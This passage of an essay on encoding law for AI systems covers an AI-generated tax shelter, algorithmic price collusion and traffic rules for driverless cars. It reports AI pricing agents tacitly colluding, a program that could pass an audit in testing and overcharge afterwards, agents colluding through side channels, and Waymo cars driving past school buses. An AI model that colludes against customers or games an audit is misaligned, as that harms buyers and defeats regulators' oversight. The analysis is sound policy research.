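The fund has made nothing overall. The taxpayer is no poorer, because the new investors paid a price that reflected the winning bet. But the taxpayer can set an $8 million loss against other gains, which saves $1.6 million at a tax rate of 20%. The new investors have to report gains that mostly arose before they paid in, so the scheme presumably needs people who will owe little tax on them.

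Congress had tried to prevent this kind of strategy with Section 1092 of the tax code, which stops people from deducting the loss on one half of a straddle while they still hold the winning half at the end of the year. The restriction does not apply here because the fund closes both halves in the same year.

Blair-Stanek and colleagues searched court decisions and IRS documents for the strategy and did not find it. Their prompt already contained many of its elements, because it came from a known scheme that also used common trust funds and straddles. The model added the change of shares between the two sales. The strategy had earned full marks for working under the laws in the prompt. In a follow-up article, excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2026), Blair-Stanek and colleagues nevertheless call it "probably a loser in court".

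### What tax law adds to its rules

Those two verdicts differ because courts can look past the text. American courts trace this power to *Gregory v. Helvering*, a 1935 Supreme Court case. Evelyn Gregory's company owned shares that she wanted to sell. If the company had handed them to her directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead, she set up a second company, moved the shares into it, dissolved it within days, took the shares and sold them. Each step fitted the statute's definition of a corporate reorganisation, which let her pay the lower tax on a capital gain. The court ruled that this was not the kind of reorganisation the statute meant, because the second company had never had any business to do.

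The economic substance doctrine grew out of such cases. *Economic Substance Has Drawn Renewed IRS Attention* (Preng, Webber and Vasquez, 2026) describes it as an anti-abuse rule that lets the government disregard a transaction that technically complies with the tax code but has no meaningful economic purpose apart from saving tax. Congress wrote it into the tax code in 2010 as section 7701(o). Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction counts only if, apart from its effect on federal income tax, it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it.

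The straddle would almost certainly fail. The two bets cancel out, so the taxpayer ends up where they started, apart from fees, and no one has a business reason to bring in new investors between closing one bet and closing the other. A court could disallow the $8 million loss. The taxpayer would then owe the $1.6 million, plus interest and a penalty of 20%, or 40% if they had not disclosed the transaction. The penalty applies even if the taxpayer acted in good faith.

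Courts often use the economic substance doctrine alongside the ordinary rules. In February, the blog Federal Tax Procedure (2026) discussed a case in which a court rejected an elaborate partnership transaction both because it misapplied partnership tax law and because it lacked economic substance.

Other countries achieve a similar result by statute, through general anti-avoidance rules. Australia's rule allows the tax office to cancel a tax benefit if obtaining it was somebody's sole or dominant purpose. Britain adopted a narrower rule in 2013. It covers only arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action, and the tax authority must consult an independent panel before using it.

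None of these rules helps if the authorities never find out about a transaction. Suppose a scheme saves an amount *S*, a court would certainly reject it, the penalty is a fraction *p* of the tax saved, and the chance of detection is *q*. Someone who uses the scheme keeps *S* if nobody notices and loses *pS* if somebody does, so, before fees and interest, they gain on average when

(1 − *q*) × *S* > *q* × *p* × *S*, or *q* < 1 / (1 + *p*).

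With a 20% penalty, the scheme pays unless the chance of detection, *q*, is above 83%. With a 40% penalty, the figure is still 71%. The doctrine alone is therefore a weak deterrent, so governments also require disclosure to raise *q*. American taxpayers must report any transaction that resembles one on the IRS list. They must also report certain large losses (for individuals, at least $2 million in a year), so our taxpayer would probably have to declare the straddle even though no official had heard of it. People who market such schemes must report them too.

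Lists of known tax schemes lag behind the market. In September, Natarajan (2026), *Tax-slashing strategy popularized by largest hedge fund faces IRS crackdown*, reported a sign that the authorities were about to act against a strategy wealthy people were already using to cut tax on their ordinary income. Adding schemes to the list has also become slower, because a federal appeals court held in 2022 that the IRS must consult the public before it lists a transaction. If AI makes new schemes easy to produce, disclosure duties that depend on a scheme's effects, such as the one for large losses, should work better than a list of known schemes.

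### Weisbach's case for standards

David Weisbach, a law professor at the University of Chicago, gave the best-known defence of such doctrines in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999). He started from the ordinary economics of rules and standards. A rule is expensive to write, so it makes sense for situations that come up often. For rare situations, it is cheaper to let a judge decide later. In most areas of law, drafters can write rules for common cases and ignore unusual ones.

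Unusual transactions become common when the tax code undertaxes them. A rule might tax 100,000 ordinary sales a year correctly and undertax three unusual ones by $10,000 each. The $30,000 loss would be too small to legislate against. But once advisers notice, they will turn thousands of ordinary sales into the undertaxed kind. A drafter who relies only on rules must cover the unusual case in advance, with a provision that will have unusual cases of its own. This is one reason tax codes grow long. If a court can disregard transactions that people contort for tax reasons, the drafter can leave the unusual case out and keep the rule short. Weisbach concluded that adding a vague standard can make the law simpler as a whole.

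*Ten Truths About Tax Shelters* (2002) argues that shelters produce nothing of value. The lawyers' work moves money from the treasury to their clients, and other taxpayers have to make up the difference.

AI can find peculiar cases sooner, which makes a standard more necessary. It might also make rules much easier to write by drafting provisions for those cases. The first effect looks stronger, because drafting seldom holds up a legislature. Schneier's *Hacking the Tax Code* (2020) describes a mistake in the 2017 tax law that left families of dead soldiers with unexpected bills of $10,000 or more. Nobody defended the mistake, but Congress didn't correct it until December 2019. Each new provision would also give AI more text to search for loopholes.

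### Certainty and the rule of law

The oldest objection to courts looking past the text is that people should be able to work out their tax before they act. In 1936 Britain's highest court sided with the Duke of Westminster, who had replaced his gardener's wages with payments under a deed because the deed payments were deductible. The judges held that people may arrange their affairs to pay less tax as long as they stay within the words of the law. On this view, a legislature that dislikes the result should change the words, and a court that goes by purpose takes over the legislature's job. The court also does this after the taxpayer has acted, which is harsh when a penalty of up to 40% depends on the outcome. The IRS added to the uncertainty after Congress enacted section 7701(o), when it announced that it did not intend to publish a list of transactions to which the section would not apply.

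A subtler objection is that much of tax law is deliberately formal. American rules let the owners of many companies choose, by ticking a box on a form, whether tax law treats the company as separate from them. This choice affects only tax, so it fails both parts of the test if they are read literally, yet the regulations expressly allow it. Congress also subsidises some investments through the tax code because they would otherwise lose money. Yadamsuren and colleagues cite the legal scholar Jonathan Choi, who found that courts create inconsistency and confusion when they apply substance-over-form doctrines to purely formal provisions.

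Defenders answer that the uncertainty of the economic substance doctrine falls mainly on people who choose transactions close to the limit of what the law allows. Someone who sells a shop to retire is in no danger from it, while someone who wants an $8 million loss and designs a transaction to produce it has less claim to certainty. Rules are not always certain either, since a taxpayer's bill may depend on a provision that only a specialist would notice.

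This answer seems right for the straddle and for Gregory's short-lived company. It is weaker for real business deals shaped partly to save tax, as nearly all large deals are. Britain made its test narrow to leave such deals alone, but a narrow test also lets more exploits through.

### Could the doctrine itself be code?

Congress wrote the economic substance doctrine into statute in 2010, but a computer still could not apply it without human judgement. Section 7701(o) applies only to transactions to which the doctrine "is relevant", and courts must decide relevance as if Congress had never enacted the section. The statute probably does not cover the ticked box, because a court would find the doctrine irrelevant to it. To code the relevance condition, a programmer would have to list every tax advantage that Congress wanted people to have for its own sake.

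The promoter could also get around a numerical rule for the part of the test about economic position, even though that part concerns money and so looks easier to codify. Suppose the rule required a transaction's expected profit before tax to be at least 10% of the tax it saves, which for the straddle would be $160,000. The promoter would then have the fund buy $4 million of government bonds paying 4%, hold them for a year and count the interest as profit from the transaction. A judge would ask what the bonds had to do with the straddle, but a program could check that only if someone had coded which steps belong to one transaction, and the promoter could read that definition and plan around it too.

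The flat-line test from the formal model is a more promising starting point, since it compares a structure with others that do the same business. Padhye (2024), in *AI-Driven Statutory Reasoning via Software Engineering Methods*, similarly suggests checking statutes against properties that should hold across related cases. For example, an agency could require that splitting a sale into two steps never changes the tax by more than 1%. This would work well as a warning, but as binding law it would have to define when two structures do the same business. Fratrič and colleagues did this by holding the sales in each country fixed, but real companies can move sales and staff as well as patents.

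The part about purpose concerns the taxpayer's reasons, and the evidence for those is in emails, fee agreements and testimony. A language model could read this evidence and give an opinion. Bloomberg Government's *Don't Trust AI, Always Verify. Tax Law Still Needs Humans—Pt. 2* (2026) rules this out, saying that generative AI cannot comprehend anti-abuse doctrines, but the evidence doesn't establish that. The models in the Shelter Check tests judged shelters poorly, but they had to decide whether strategies worked under the laws supplied, and the tests did not cover the doctrine separately.

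Even a model that judged purpose well would change the doctrine by letting people consult it quickly. Today a promoter cannot test a scheme on the judge beforehand. If the tax authority used a model that promoters could also run or closely imitate, they could test a thousand versions of a scheme overnight, each with its own set of emails explaining the business purpose, and sell the one that passed. This would give an AI the fast feedback that Schneier thought it needs and that tax law has not so far provided. An agency could keep its model secret and use it only to choose whom to audit, but a person would still have to make the decision that binds the taxpayer.

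## Pricing algorithms and the law against price-fixing

A pricing program gets feedback as soon as customers buy or stay away, while the promoter of a tax scheme may wait years to learn whether it works. The program's goal is also a number, profit. Most markets have few rules about what a seller may charge, and the main one forbids competitors to agree on prices. Two programs can keep prices high without agreeing on anything, so the loophole is in the legal concept of an agreement.

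The US ban on price-fixing comes from the Sherman Act of 1890. In rulings of 1939 and 1946, courts found companies guilty of collusion without an explicit agreement, but later judges required more proof, as Hartline, Long and Zhang explain in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024). In 1993 the Supreme Court described tacit collusion, in which a few firms keep prices high because each recognises that this benefits them all, as "not in itself unlawful". A court may still infer an agreement from circumstantial evidence, but similar high prices are not enough without other evidence that tends to rule out independent decisions.

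Judges adopted this position because a court can't easily order a company to ignore how its rivals will probably respond to its prices. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, raised this problem in 1988. The owner of a petrol station, for example, can't help knowing what the station across the road will do.

European Union law goes a little further. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits "concerted practices" as well as agreements, which covers looser contacts such as competitors telling each other their plans. In a 2016 case about Eturas, a Lithuanian travel booking system, the EU's Court of Justice held that travel agencies could be liable if they knew of a message announcing a cap on discounts and did not distance themselves from it. But the law still requires some contact, so a company may watch its competitors' prices and adapt to them.

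High prices that algorithms reach independently are an exploit, because the ban on price-fixing is meant to give customers competitive prices. Anti-avoidance standards let a tax court look past the text of the law, but competition law has no general equivalent.

### How two sellers can keep prices high without talking

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, describe a simple market that several experiments have used. Two sellers each pay $1 to make a unit of their product. Customers prefer the cheaper one, but they don't all switch at once, and some buy nothing if both are expensive. If each round is a week, the demand formula gives these profits:

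| A's price | B's price | A's weekly profit | B's weekly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.47 | $1.47 | $22.3 | $22.3 |
| $1.92 | $1.92 | $33.8 | $33.8 |
| $1.66 | $1.92 | $41.2 | $20.1 |

At the competitive price of $1.47, neither seller can earn more by changing its price while the other's stays the same. A single owner of both businesses would charge $1.92, the joint-profit price. That price is unstable if the sellers think only about this week, because A can earn an extra $7.4 by cutting its price to $1.66 and taking many of B's customers.

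Suppose B responds by dropping to $1.47 the next week, and A has to follow. A then earns $11.50 a week less than it did before cutting its price, so one week of punishment more than cancels the gain. If both sellers expect this, neither cuts its price, even if they never communicate.

Whether it works depends on patience. Let δ be what a dollar next week is worth to A today, and let D, C and N be A's weekly profits from undercutting, from the high price and from the competitive price. If the price war would last for ever, undercutting does not pay when

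D − C ≤ δ / (1 − δ) × (C − N), or δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N).

The threshold here is 7.4 / 18.9, or 0.39, so sellers who value a dollar received next week at 40 cents or more today can sustain the high price.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, derive the same condition for sellers who can choose only between the high price and the competitive one. They then suppose that B notices a price cut only with probability ρ, which reduces the expected punishment to ρ × (C − N). If B notices one cut in ten, the threshold in the example rises from 0.39 to 0.87. Regulators worry about competitors who share data because a seller that can see every price can punish every cut.

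### Programs that learned to do it

In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues showed that simple learning programs can arrive at this arrangement on their own. Their programs used Q-learning, which keeps a table of how much each price seems to earn in the long run, given the prices both sellers charged last time. It tries prices at random, updates the table and gradually settles on the prices that seem to earn the most. Each program received only its own profit as a reward, and no instructions in words.

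The pricing programs earned roughly 70% to 90% of the extra profit they would have gained by maximizing their joint profit instead of competing. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then raised their prices back over several rounds. Jason Hartline's survey *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) points out that an investigator who read the source code of such programs would find no intent to collude.

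Critics questioned whether the programs had really learned a collusive strategy. They also questioned whether any business would use programs that needed hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice. Language models don't need that practice. Fish and colleagues put two agents based on GPT-4 in the same market for 300 rounds. Each agent received its own costs, sales and profits and both sellers' past prices, and it could leave notes for its next round. Neither agent was given the demand formula or told that its competitor was a computer.

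The agents' instructions made long-run profit the top priority and did not mention cooperation or retaliation. When one version added that they "should not take actions which undermine profitability", profits came close to the joint maximum, and prices sometimes went above $1.92. A second version included the reminder that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". With that version, the average price was $1.69, still 15% above the competitive level, and the average profit was $28.6. A company could choose either text in good faith. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it said it would not.

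They also told the agents that earlier profit is better than later profit. By the formula above, less patient sellers should find high prices harder to sustain, but the average price hardly moved. In February 2026 they repeated the test using GPT-5.2 with the first set of instructions, and the average price was $1.79.

To find out why the agents kept prices high, Fish and colleagues replaced some of the agents' notes with a warning to avoid price wars. This raised the next price by about 4 cents on average, while notes recommending undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. This is good evidence that the agents keep prices high partly to avoid price wars. The evidence that they punish each other is weaker. Under the first set of instructions, a 10-cent cut by one seller led the other to cut by about one cent in the next round, a far milder response than the price war in the example.

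### More sellers, and sellers that differ

Keppo and colleagues tested how well these high prices hold up when the sellers differ more. Their agents, based on an open model from DeepSeek, were given their costs, up to 100 rounds of history and an instruction to maximise discounted profit, with the discount factor δ stated as a number. Two patient agents (δ = 0.95) settled at $1.80, 22% above the competitive price. Two agents told to care only about the current round charged the competitive price. Prices were 10% above the competitive price when a patient agent faced an impatient one, and 7% above it when only one of two patient agents could see its competitor's past prices. Q-learning programs paired with language models never settled on a stable high price.

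Adding sellers seemed to help even more. Keppo and colleagues report that prices were 36% too high with three agents, 11% with four and only 3% with five. But they measured all of these against $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. In their own demand formula, the competitive price falls as more sellers join, which changes the picture:

| Sellers | Agents' price | Competitive price for that number of sellers | Difference |
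|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | 15% |

Three agents reached exactly the price that a single owner of all three businesses would choose. With five agents, prices never settled. The figure for them is the lowest price any of them charged in the last round, which was still well above the competitive level. Adding competitors beyond three weakens the effect, but less than the published percentages suggest.

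The results also depend on the model. Two patient agents based on GPT-5-mini charged 57% more than the competitive price, and 42% more when only one of them could see the other's prices. A plain instruction to avoid collusion lowered two patient agents' price to $1.04, which is just above cost and below the $1.47 that self-interested sellers would have charged in competition. At $1.04, each seller in the example would earn about $2 a week instead of $22, so few companies would add the instruction voluntarily.

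### Auditing regret

Breyer's question may have an answer when the seller is a program, because a regulator can require software to ignore competitors' likely reactions and check whether it did. Hartline and colleagues propose checking this by measuring regret, which is how much more a seller could have earned by pricing differently while everyone else's prices stayed the same.

The audit looks at each price the seller used and asks whether another price would have done better on those same occasions. Let *u*<sub>t</sub>(*p*) be the seller's profit in round *t* if it had charged *p*, and let σ be a rule that replaces each price with another, such as "whenever you charged $1.92, charge $1.66". Over *T* rounds, the seller's regret is

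the maximum over all rules σ of (1/*T*) × Σ [*u*<sub>t</sub>(σ(*p*<sub>t</sub>)) − *u*<sub>t</sub>(*p*<sub>t</sub>)].

In the two-seller example, a seller that always charges $1.92 while its competitor does the same fails the standard. Its regret is $7.4 a week, the extra profit it would have made by charging $1.66. If both sellers charge $1.47, neither has any regret, so both pass. A seller can't defend a high price by arguing that a cut would start a price war, because the calculation holds the competitor's prices fixed. A seller can meet the standard whatever its competitors do, much as a pupil under a strategy-proof procedure can safely rank schools honestly whatever other pupils do.

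Checking each price separately matters when a seller knows something about its customers. In one of Hartline and colleagues' examples, two sellers should charge about 50 and 55 cents, but one charges everybody 66 cents. The other recognises customers who won't pay much and charges them 30 cents, and everyone else 66. No single price would earn this second seller more, so it would pass a simpler test that checks only for that. The full audit shows that it should have charged 60 cents whenever it charged 66.

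The auditor uses records of real trading because a program could cheat a laboratory test, as Volkswagen cheated emissions tests. It could compete during the test and charge high prices afterwards. Trading records show only what sold at the prices the seller charged, so the program must sometimes try other prices. A stricter audit also needs much more data. By the formula in Hartline's survey, halving the regret the audit tolerates requires four times as many rounds.

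### High prices that pass

The audit depends on the seller's costs, which a regulator may not know. A seller with a cost of $1.53 would maximize its profit by charging $1.92 if its competitor also charged $1.92. If the regulator accepts that costs might be that high, a seller whose true cost is $1 can charge $1.92, the price that maximizes the sellers' joint profit, and pass the audit.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) found the same weakness in a simulation where two Q-learning programs had settled above the competitive price. At one program's true cost of 0.1, its estimated regret was 0.012, twice the researchers' example limit. At an assumed cost of 0.3, the estimate fell to 0.003 and the program passed. The researchers conclude that regulators may have to investigate what costs are reasonable in each industry. Although the audit's arithmetic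 is fully codified, somebody has to judge the cost used in it.

Another problem arises when only one seller meets the standard. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, proved that prices can then stay near the monopoly level even if neither seller ever threatens or punishes the other. A small example shows how. One customer comes each day, will pay up to $1, and buys from the cheaper of two sellers, who have no costs. Competition should drive the price almost to zero. Seller B ignores everything that happens and picks a price at random, $1 on 55% of days and 50 cents on the others. Seller A learns its best response:

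- At 49 cents, A always makes the sale and earns 49 cents a day.
- At 99 cents, A makes the sale on 55% of days and earns about 54 cents a day.

A therefore charges 99 cents, and the customer pays 77 cents on average. A has no regret and passes the audit. B fails because it could have charged 98 cents every day and always made the sale. But B has a good reason not to, since A would soon learn to charge 97.

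Arunachaleswaran and colleagues concluded that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to include such cases. Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, replied that collusion requires at least two parties, and that here only B behaves uncompetitively. The label makes no difference to the customer. Both sides agree that the audit works only if every seller has to pass it.

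That would be a large extension of the law. As Hartline acknowledges, a regulator may struggle to tell a manipulator like B from a seller who never thinks hard about prices. A shop that hasn't changed its price list for a year could fail the audit through inattention. If the law applied only to software, B could avoid it by having an employee draw the price at random each morning.

### What the new laws forbid

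Legal responses so far have mostly targeted shared software and shared data, where something resembling an agreement is easier to find. In August 2024, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords, alleging that landlords used the software to share confidential information and align their rents. The allegation fits the traditional theory of price-fixing, with the software as the channel of communication.

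In a settlement that the department announced in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using confidential data from competing landlords when its software calculates a rent. It may train its models on such data only if the data is at least a year old. It also agreed to remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned competing landlords' rents. The settlement does not bind RealPage's competitors, and RealPage may still use publicly advertised rents.

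New York went further for housing. Since December 2025, a state law has prohibited landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the recommendation of software that collects and analyses rental data from two or more landlords. Supplying such software to help landlords avoid competing is also illegal. The law is not limited to confidential data, so switching to advertised rents would not necessarily avoid the ban. But it does not apply to hotels, petrol or groceries, or to landlords whose software learns only from their own lettings.

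California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, regulates "common pricing algorithms" in all industries. These are methods that two or more people use and that rely on competitors' data to influence prices. The law bans using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and coercing someone into adopting the price it recommends. It also makes a price-fixing case easier to start, because the complaint no longer has to contain facts tending to rule out independent action. To win, the plaintiff must still prove a conspiracy or coercion, so the law might not apply to two shops that voluntarily follow the same algorithm's recommendations with no understanding between them.

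Hiding competitors' prices from pricing programs may have the side effect of raising prices. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) models sellers that estimate demand from their own sales and ignore competitors' prices. If these sellers experiment too little, their prices can settle almost anywhere, and in one simulation they ended near the level that maximises joint profit. Sellers that take competitors' prices into account earn more than those that don't, and if all sellers do so, prices converge to the competitive level. This suggests that letting programs see competitors' prices can benefit customers. But the sellers in this model aim only to maximise profit in the current round, so they could not learn to threaten a price war. When Keppo and colleagues tested patient language models, hiding prices from one side helped customers.

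None of these measures clearly covers Fish and colleagues' experiment, where each seller had its own agent and the agents communicated only through their prices. In a May 2026 speech that Fish and colleagues quote, a Justice Department official warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." The warning gives companies a reason to find out how their software sets prices, but it does not make high prices illegal without an agreement.

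The legal position may differ if the agents can talk. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude. If that happened in a real market, investigators might find messages just like a human cartel's. A court would then have to decide whether two companies have made an agreement if their software made one without any employee knowing.

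## Traffic law rewritten for driverless cars

Unlike a pricing program, which receives its competitors' prices as numbers, a driverless car must use cameras, radar and laser scanners to work out what is on the road before it can apply any rule. It must also sometimes break a rule to avoid hurting someone. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) points out that legislators wrote the rules for people and relied on drivers' common sense to fill the gaps. Traffic codes don't explain, for example, that a child may be chasing a ball that rolls into the street.

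Even so, much of traffic law looks easy to codify. It consists largely of speed limits, signs and painted lines, and a driverless car needs some exact version of it to drive.

### Putting a rule into logic

German law requires drivers to keep far enough behind the vehicle ahead that they can generally stop behind it even if it brakes suddenly. A computer can't apply this until somebody defines "far enough" in terms of positions and speeds.

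In 2017 Albert Rizaldi and colleagues showed how to codify traffic rules with Isabelle, a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof). They started with Germany's overtaking rules, three of them according to *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021). They first wrote the rules in logic, leaving terms such as "safe distance" undefined. Then they defined each term by the cars' positions, speeds and accelerations, and produced a program that checks a recorded drive for breaches.

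Sebastian Maierhofer and colleagues used temporal logic, which deals with what holds over time, to formalise German motorway rules and later the rules for intersections. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) surveys this work, which also draws on the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. In simplified form, their distance rule for a car *a* and another car *b* looks like this:

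always [ ahead(*b*, *a*) ∧ ¬ once<sub>0–3 s</sub> cut_in(*b*, *a*) → gap(*a*, *b*) ≥ *d* ]

In words: at every moment, if *b* is ahead of *a* in the same lane and has not cut in front of it during the last three seconds, the gap between them must be at least *d*. The time limit requires a variant called metric temporal logic. As *TR2MTL* (2024) explains, ordinary linear temporal logic is unsuitable for expressing durations. (That project used a language model to translate the rules.)

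The German provision on distance makes no exception for when another car cuts in. Without one, drivers would break the rule whenever somebody squeezed in front of them, so whoever writes the formula has to add the exception and choose how many seconds it allows.

A formula soon becomes unreadable if every exception is written as a condition before the arrow. *Traffic Rule Formalization for Autonomous Vehicle* (Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a logic in which a general rule holds unless a higher-ranked rule overrides it, much as the programming language Catala handles exceptions in statutes. The paper tests this logic on an overtaking rule from Queensland, Australia, and marks each part of the rule as an obligation, a prohibition or a permission.

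### How far is far enough?

The safe distance *d* follows from school physics. A car travelling at speed *v* that brakes at a constant rate *b* needs *v*²/2*b* to stop. The rear car also covers some ground before it starts to brake. If its reaction time is *t*, the gap has to be

*d* = *v*<sub>rear</sub> × *t* + *v*<sub>rear</sub>² / 2*b*<sub>rear</sub> − *v*<sub>front</sub>² / 2*b*<sub>front</sub>.

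Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the reaction time is one second, the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² and the front car at 8 m/s². The rear car travels 30 metres while reacting and 75 metres while braking. The front car stops in 56.25 metres. The gap needed is 30 + 75 − 56.25 = 48.75 metres.

This formula has a mistake that a proof would expose. Suppose the cars swap brakes, so that the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 6. The formula gives 11.25 metres, but a car following at 11.5 metres would crash. Three seconds after the rear car starts to brake, both cars are doing 6 m/s and the rear car has gained 12 metres on the front one. The formula compares only the places where the cars would stop, but these cars would collide before either stopped. Rizaldi and two colleagues had dealt with this problem in 2016 by working through every possible arrangement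 of the two stopping distances, and proved that their checker accepts every safe gap and no others.

A proof can't supply the numbers, though. The law fixes neither the reaction time nor how hard either car brakes, and the answer depends heavily on all three:

| Assumption | Gap needed at 30 m/s |
|---|---|
| As in the example | 48.75 m |
| Reaction time of half a second | 33.75 m |
| Front car brakes at 6 m/s² | 30 m |
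| Front car brakes at 10 m/s² | 60 m |
| Rear car manages only 5 m/s² on a damp road | 63.75 m |
| Front car hits something and stops dead | 105 m |

Britain's Highway Code advises a gap of at least two seconds on fast roads, which is 60 metres at this speed. A manufacturer that wanted its cars to get through traffic more quickly could defend a gap of 34 metres by pointing out that computers react faster than people.

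The choice matters more for a computer than for a person because of how the car's planning software chooses its path and speed. A typical planner compares many possible paths for the next few seconds, rejects those that break a rule and takes the best of the rest. If it scores paths by progress, and a shorter gap lets fewer cars cut in, the best legal path will often follow the car in front at exactly 48.75 metres. A careful person who had never heard of the formula would drop back a bit in poor light or behind an erratic driver. The planner leaves that extra margin only if its scoring rewards it. If the front car then brakes at 9 m/s² instead of 8, the car behind hits it at about 31 km/h, even though it complied with the formula until the front car braked.

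The formula also has a loophole because it applies only to the car behind. A car whose planner minimises travel time could pull in ten metres ahead of a lorry, and the exception for cutting in would excuse the lorry for being too close. German law closes this loophole with a standard that allows drivers to change lanes only if they endanger nobody.

### Duties that conflict

*Overview of Tools Supporting Planning for Automated Driving* (2020) describes a common answer to the problem that a car must sometimes break one rule to satisfy a more important one. Engineers write a rulebook that ranks the rules, and the planner breaks a lower-ranked rule before a higher-ranked one. A short rulebook might be:

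1. Do not hit anyone.
2. Do not cross a solid line.
3. Do not hold up traffic.

If a child runs out and the car can't stop in time, the planner will correctly swerve across the line. But if a van has broken down in a lane with a solid line beside it, waiting breaks only the third rule, so the car will wait until the van is towed. Swapping the second and third rules would let the car pass the van, but the car would then also cross solid lines to pass slow drivers. Neither order works, so the rule about the line needs an exception.

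A computer could almost apply Britain's rule on crossing a solid white line, because speed is easy to measure. Drivers may cross the line, if necessary and safe, to pass a stationary vehicle, or a bicycle, horse or road maintenance vehicle moving at 10 mph or less. But cars waiting at a red light are also stationary, so a driverless car's planner that had only the list of exceptions could exploit the rule to overtake the whole queue. Only the word "necessary" rules this out. Australia's road rules close this gap by providing that a vehicle is not an obstruction merely because it has stopped in traffic, but they still let drivers cross the line only where this is "necessary and reasonable, in all the circumstances".

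"Reasonable" has the open texture that Hart described. It may be reasonable to pass a dustcart after a minute but not after five seconds, and the answer changes if the crew are climbing back in. Unless a programmer replaces the word with a fixed waiting time, someone or something must judge what is reasonable on the spot. In a driverless car, either a trained model makes that judgement or the car stops and calls a person in a remote office.

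Police officers' signals are the reverse case, because the rule is simple but the facts are hard to establish. The rule that an officer's instruction overrides signs and traffic lights takes one line in a logic with ranked exceptions. But the software has to recognise that the person in the road is an officer and not a builder in a yellow jacket, that the raised palm means stop, and that the signal is meant for this car.

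### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act allows a vehicle to drive itself only if it can do so "safely and legally". The Act became law on 20 May 2024, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. When deciding whether a vehicle meets this standard, the Transport Secretary must consider a statement of safety principles. The Act requires the statement to aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. British courts already use almost the same phrase to decide whether a person is guilty of careless driving.

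The Department for Transport published a draft of the statement in June 2026, in the consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026). The draft contains ten principles, including that self-driving vehicles should obey traffic laws and the Highway Code, respond to hazards proactively, behave predictably and follow instructions from the emergency services. It doesn't rank the principles, so it doesn't resolve the case of the van and the solid line.

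The department had asked the public what careful and competent driving means, and reported that no clear definition emerged. People listed behaviours such as anticipating hazards and avoiding harsh braking. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete test that would compare the car with a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

The department also considered a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It rejected this because British trials are too small to produce statistically significant results, and because collision figures arrive too late to help decide whether to allow a car on the road initially.

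The principles are still a draft. The consultation closed on 9 September, and the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) expects the final version to go before Parliament in 2027. The government expects to have the full framework in place late that year, according to Beyond the Vote (2026).

Under this standard, an official could reject a car that follows at 48.75 metres in heavy rain, even if its formula allows that distance. But engineers can't put "careful and competent" into a planner, so they still have to choose a reaction time and a braking rate without knowing which values the official will accept.

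Judging driverless cars on their behaviour as well as their crash figures seems sensible. The consultation paper cites research by Waymo, Alphabet's American driverless taxi company, which found that its cars had 85% fewer serious injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. But over the past year or so, its cars have repeatedly done things that a learner would fail a driving test for.

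### Waymo and the school buses

Texas law clearly requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals and to stay stopped until the signals stop. From September 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove on while the signals were still showing, often after first stopping correctly.

Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the federal car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The software had a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August, Waymo released an update that changed how the software predicted other road users' movements. Cars waiting for a school bus then sometimes calculated that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of the way.

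The cars had detected the bus and yielded to it, so the main problem was judgement rather than perception. The software ranked getting out of the way above staying put for the bus. Waymo reversed that order, and all 3,067 cars had the fix by 17 November. The filing lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from the regulator, mentions 19 incidents documented by the Austin school district, which had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses.

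The next case had a different cause. The car's software requested human judgement at the right moment, but the human got a simple question of fact wrong. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up children and asked a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigators, also records that five other vehicles passed the bus.

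The incidents continued, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 cars into whether the software update had been adequate. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA has not yet determined their causes.

### The closed freeway lanes

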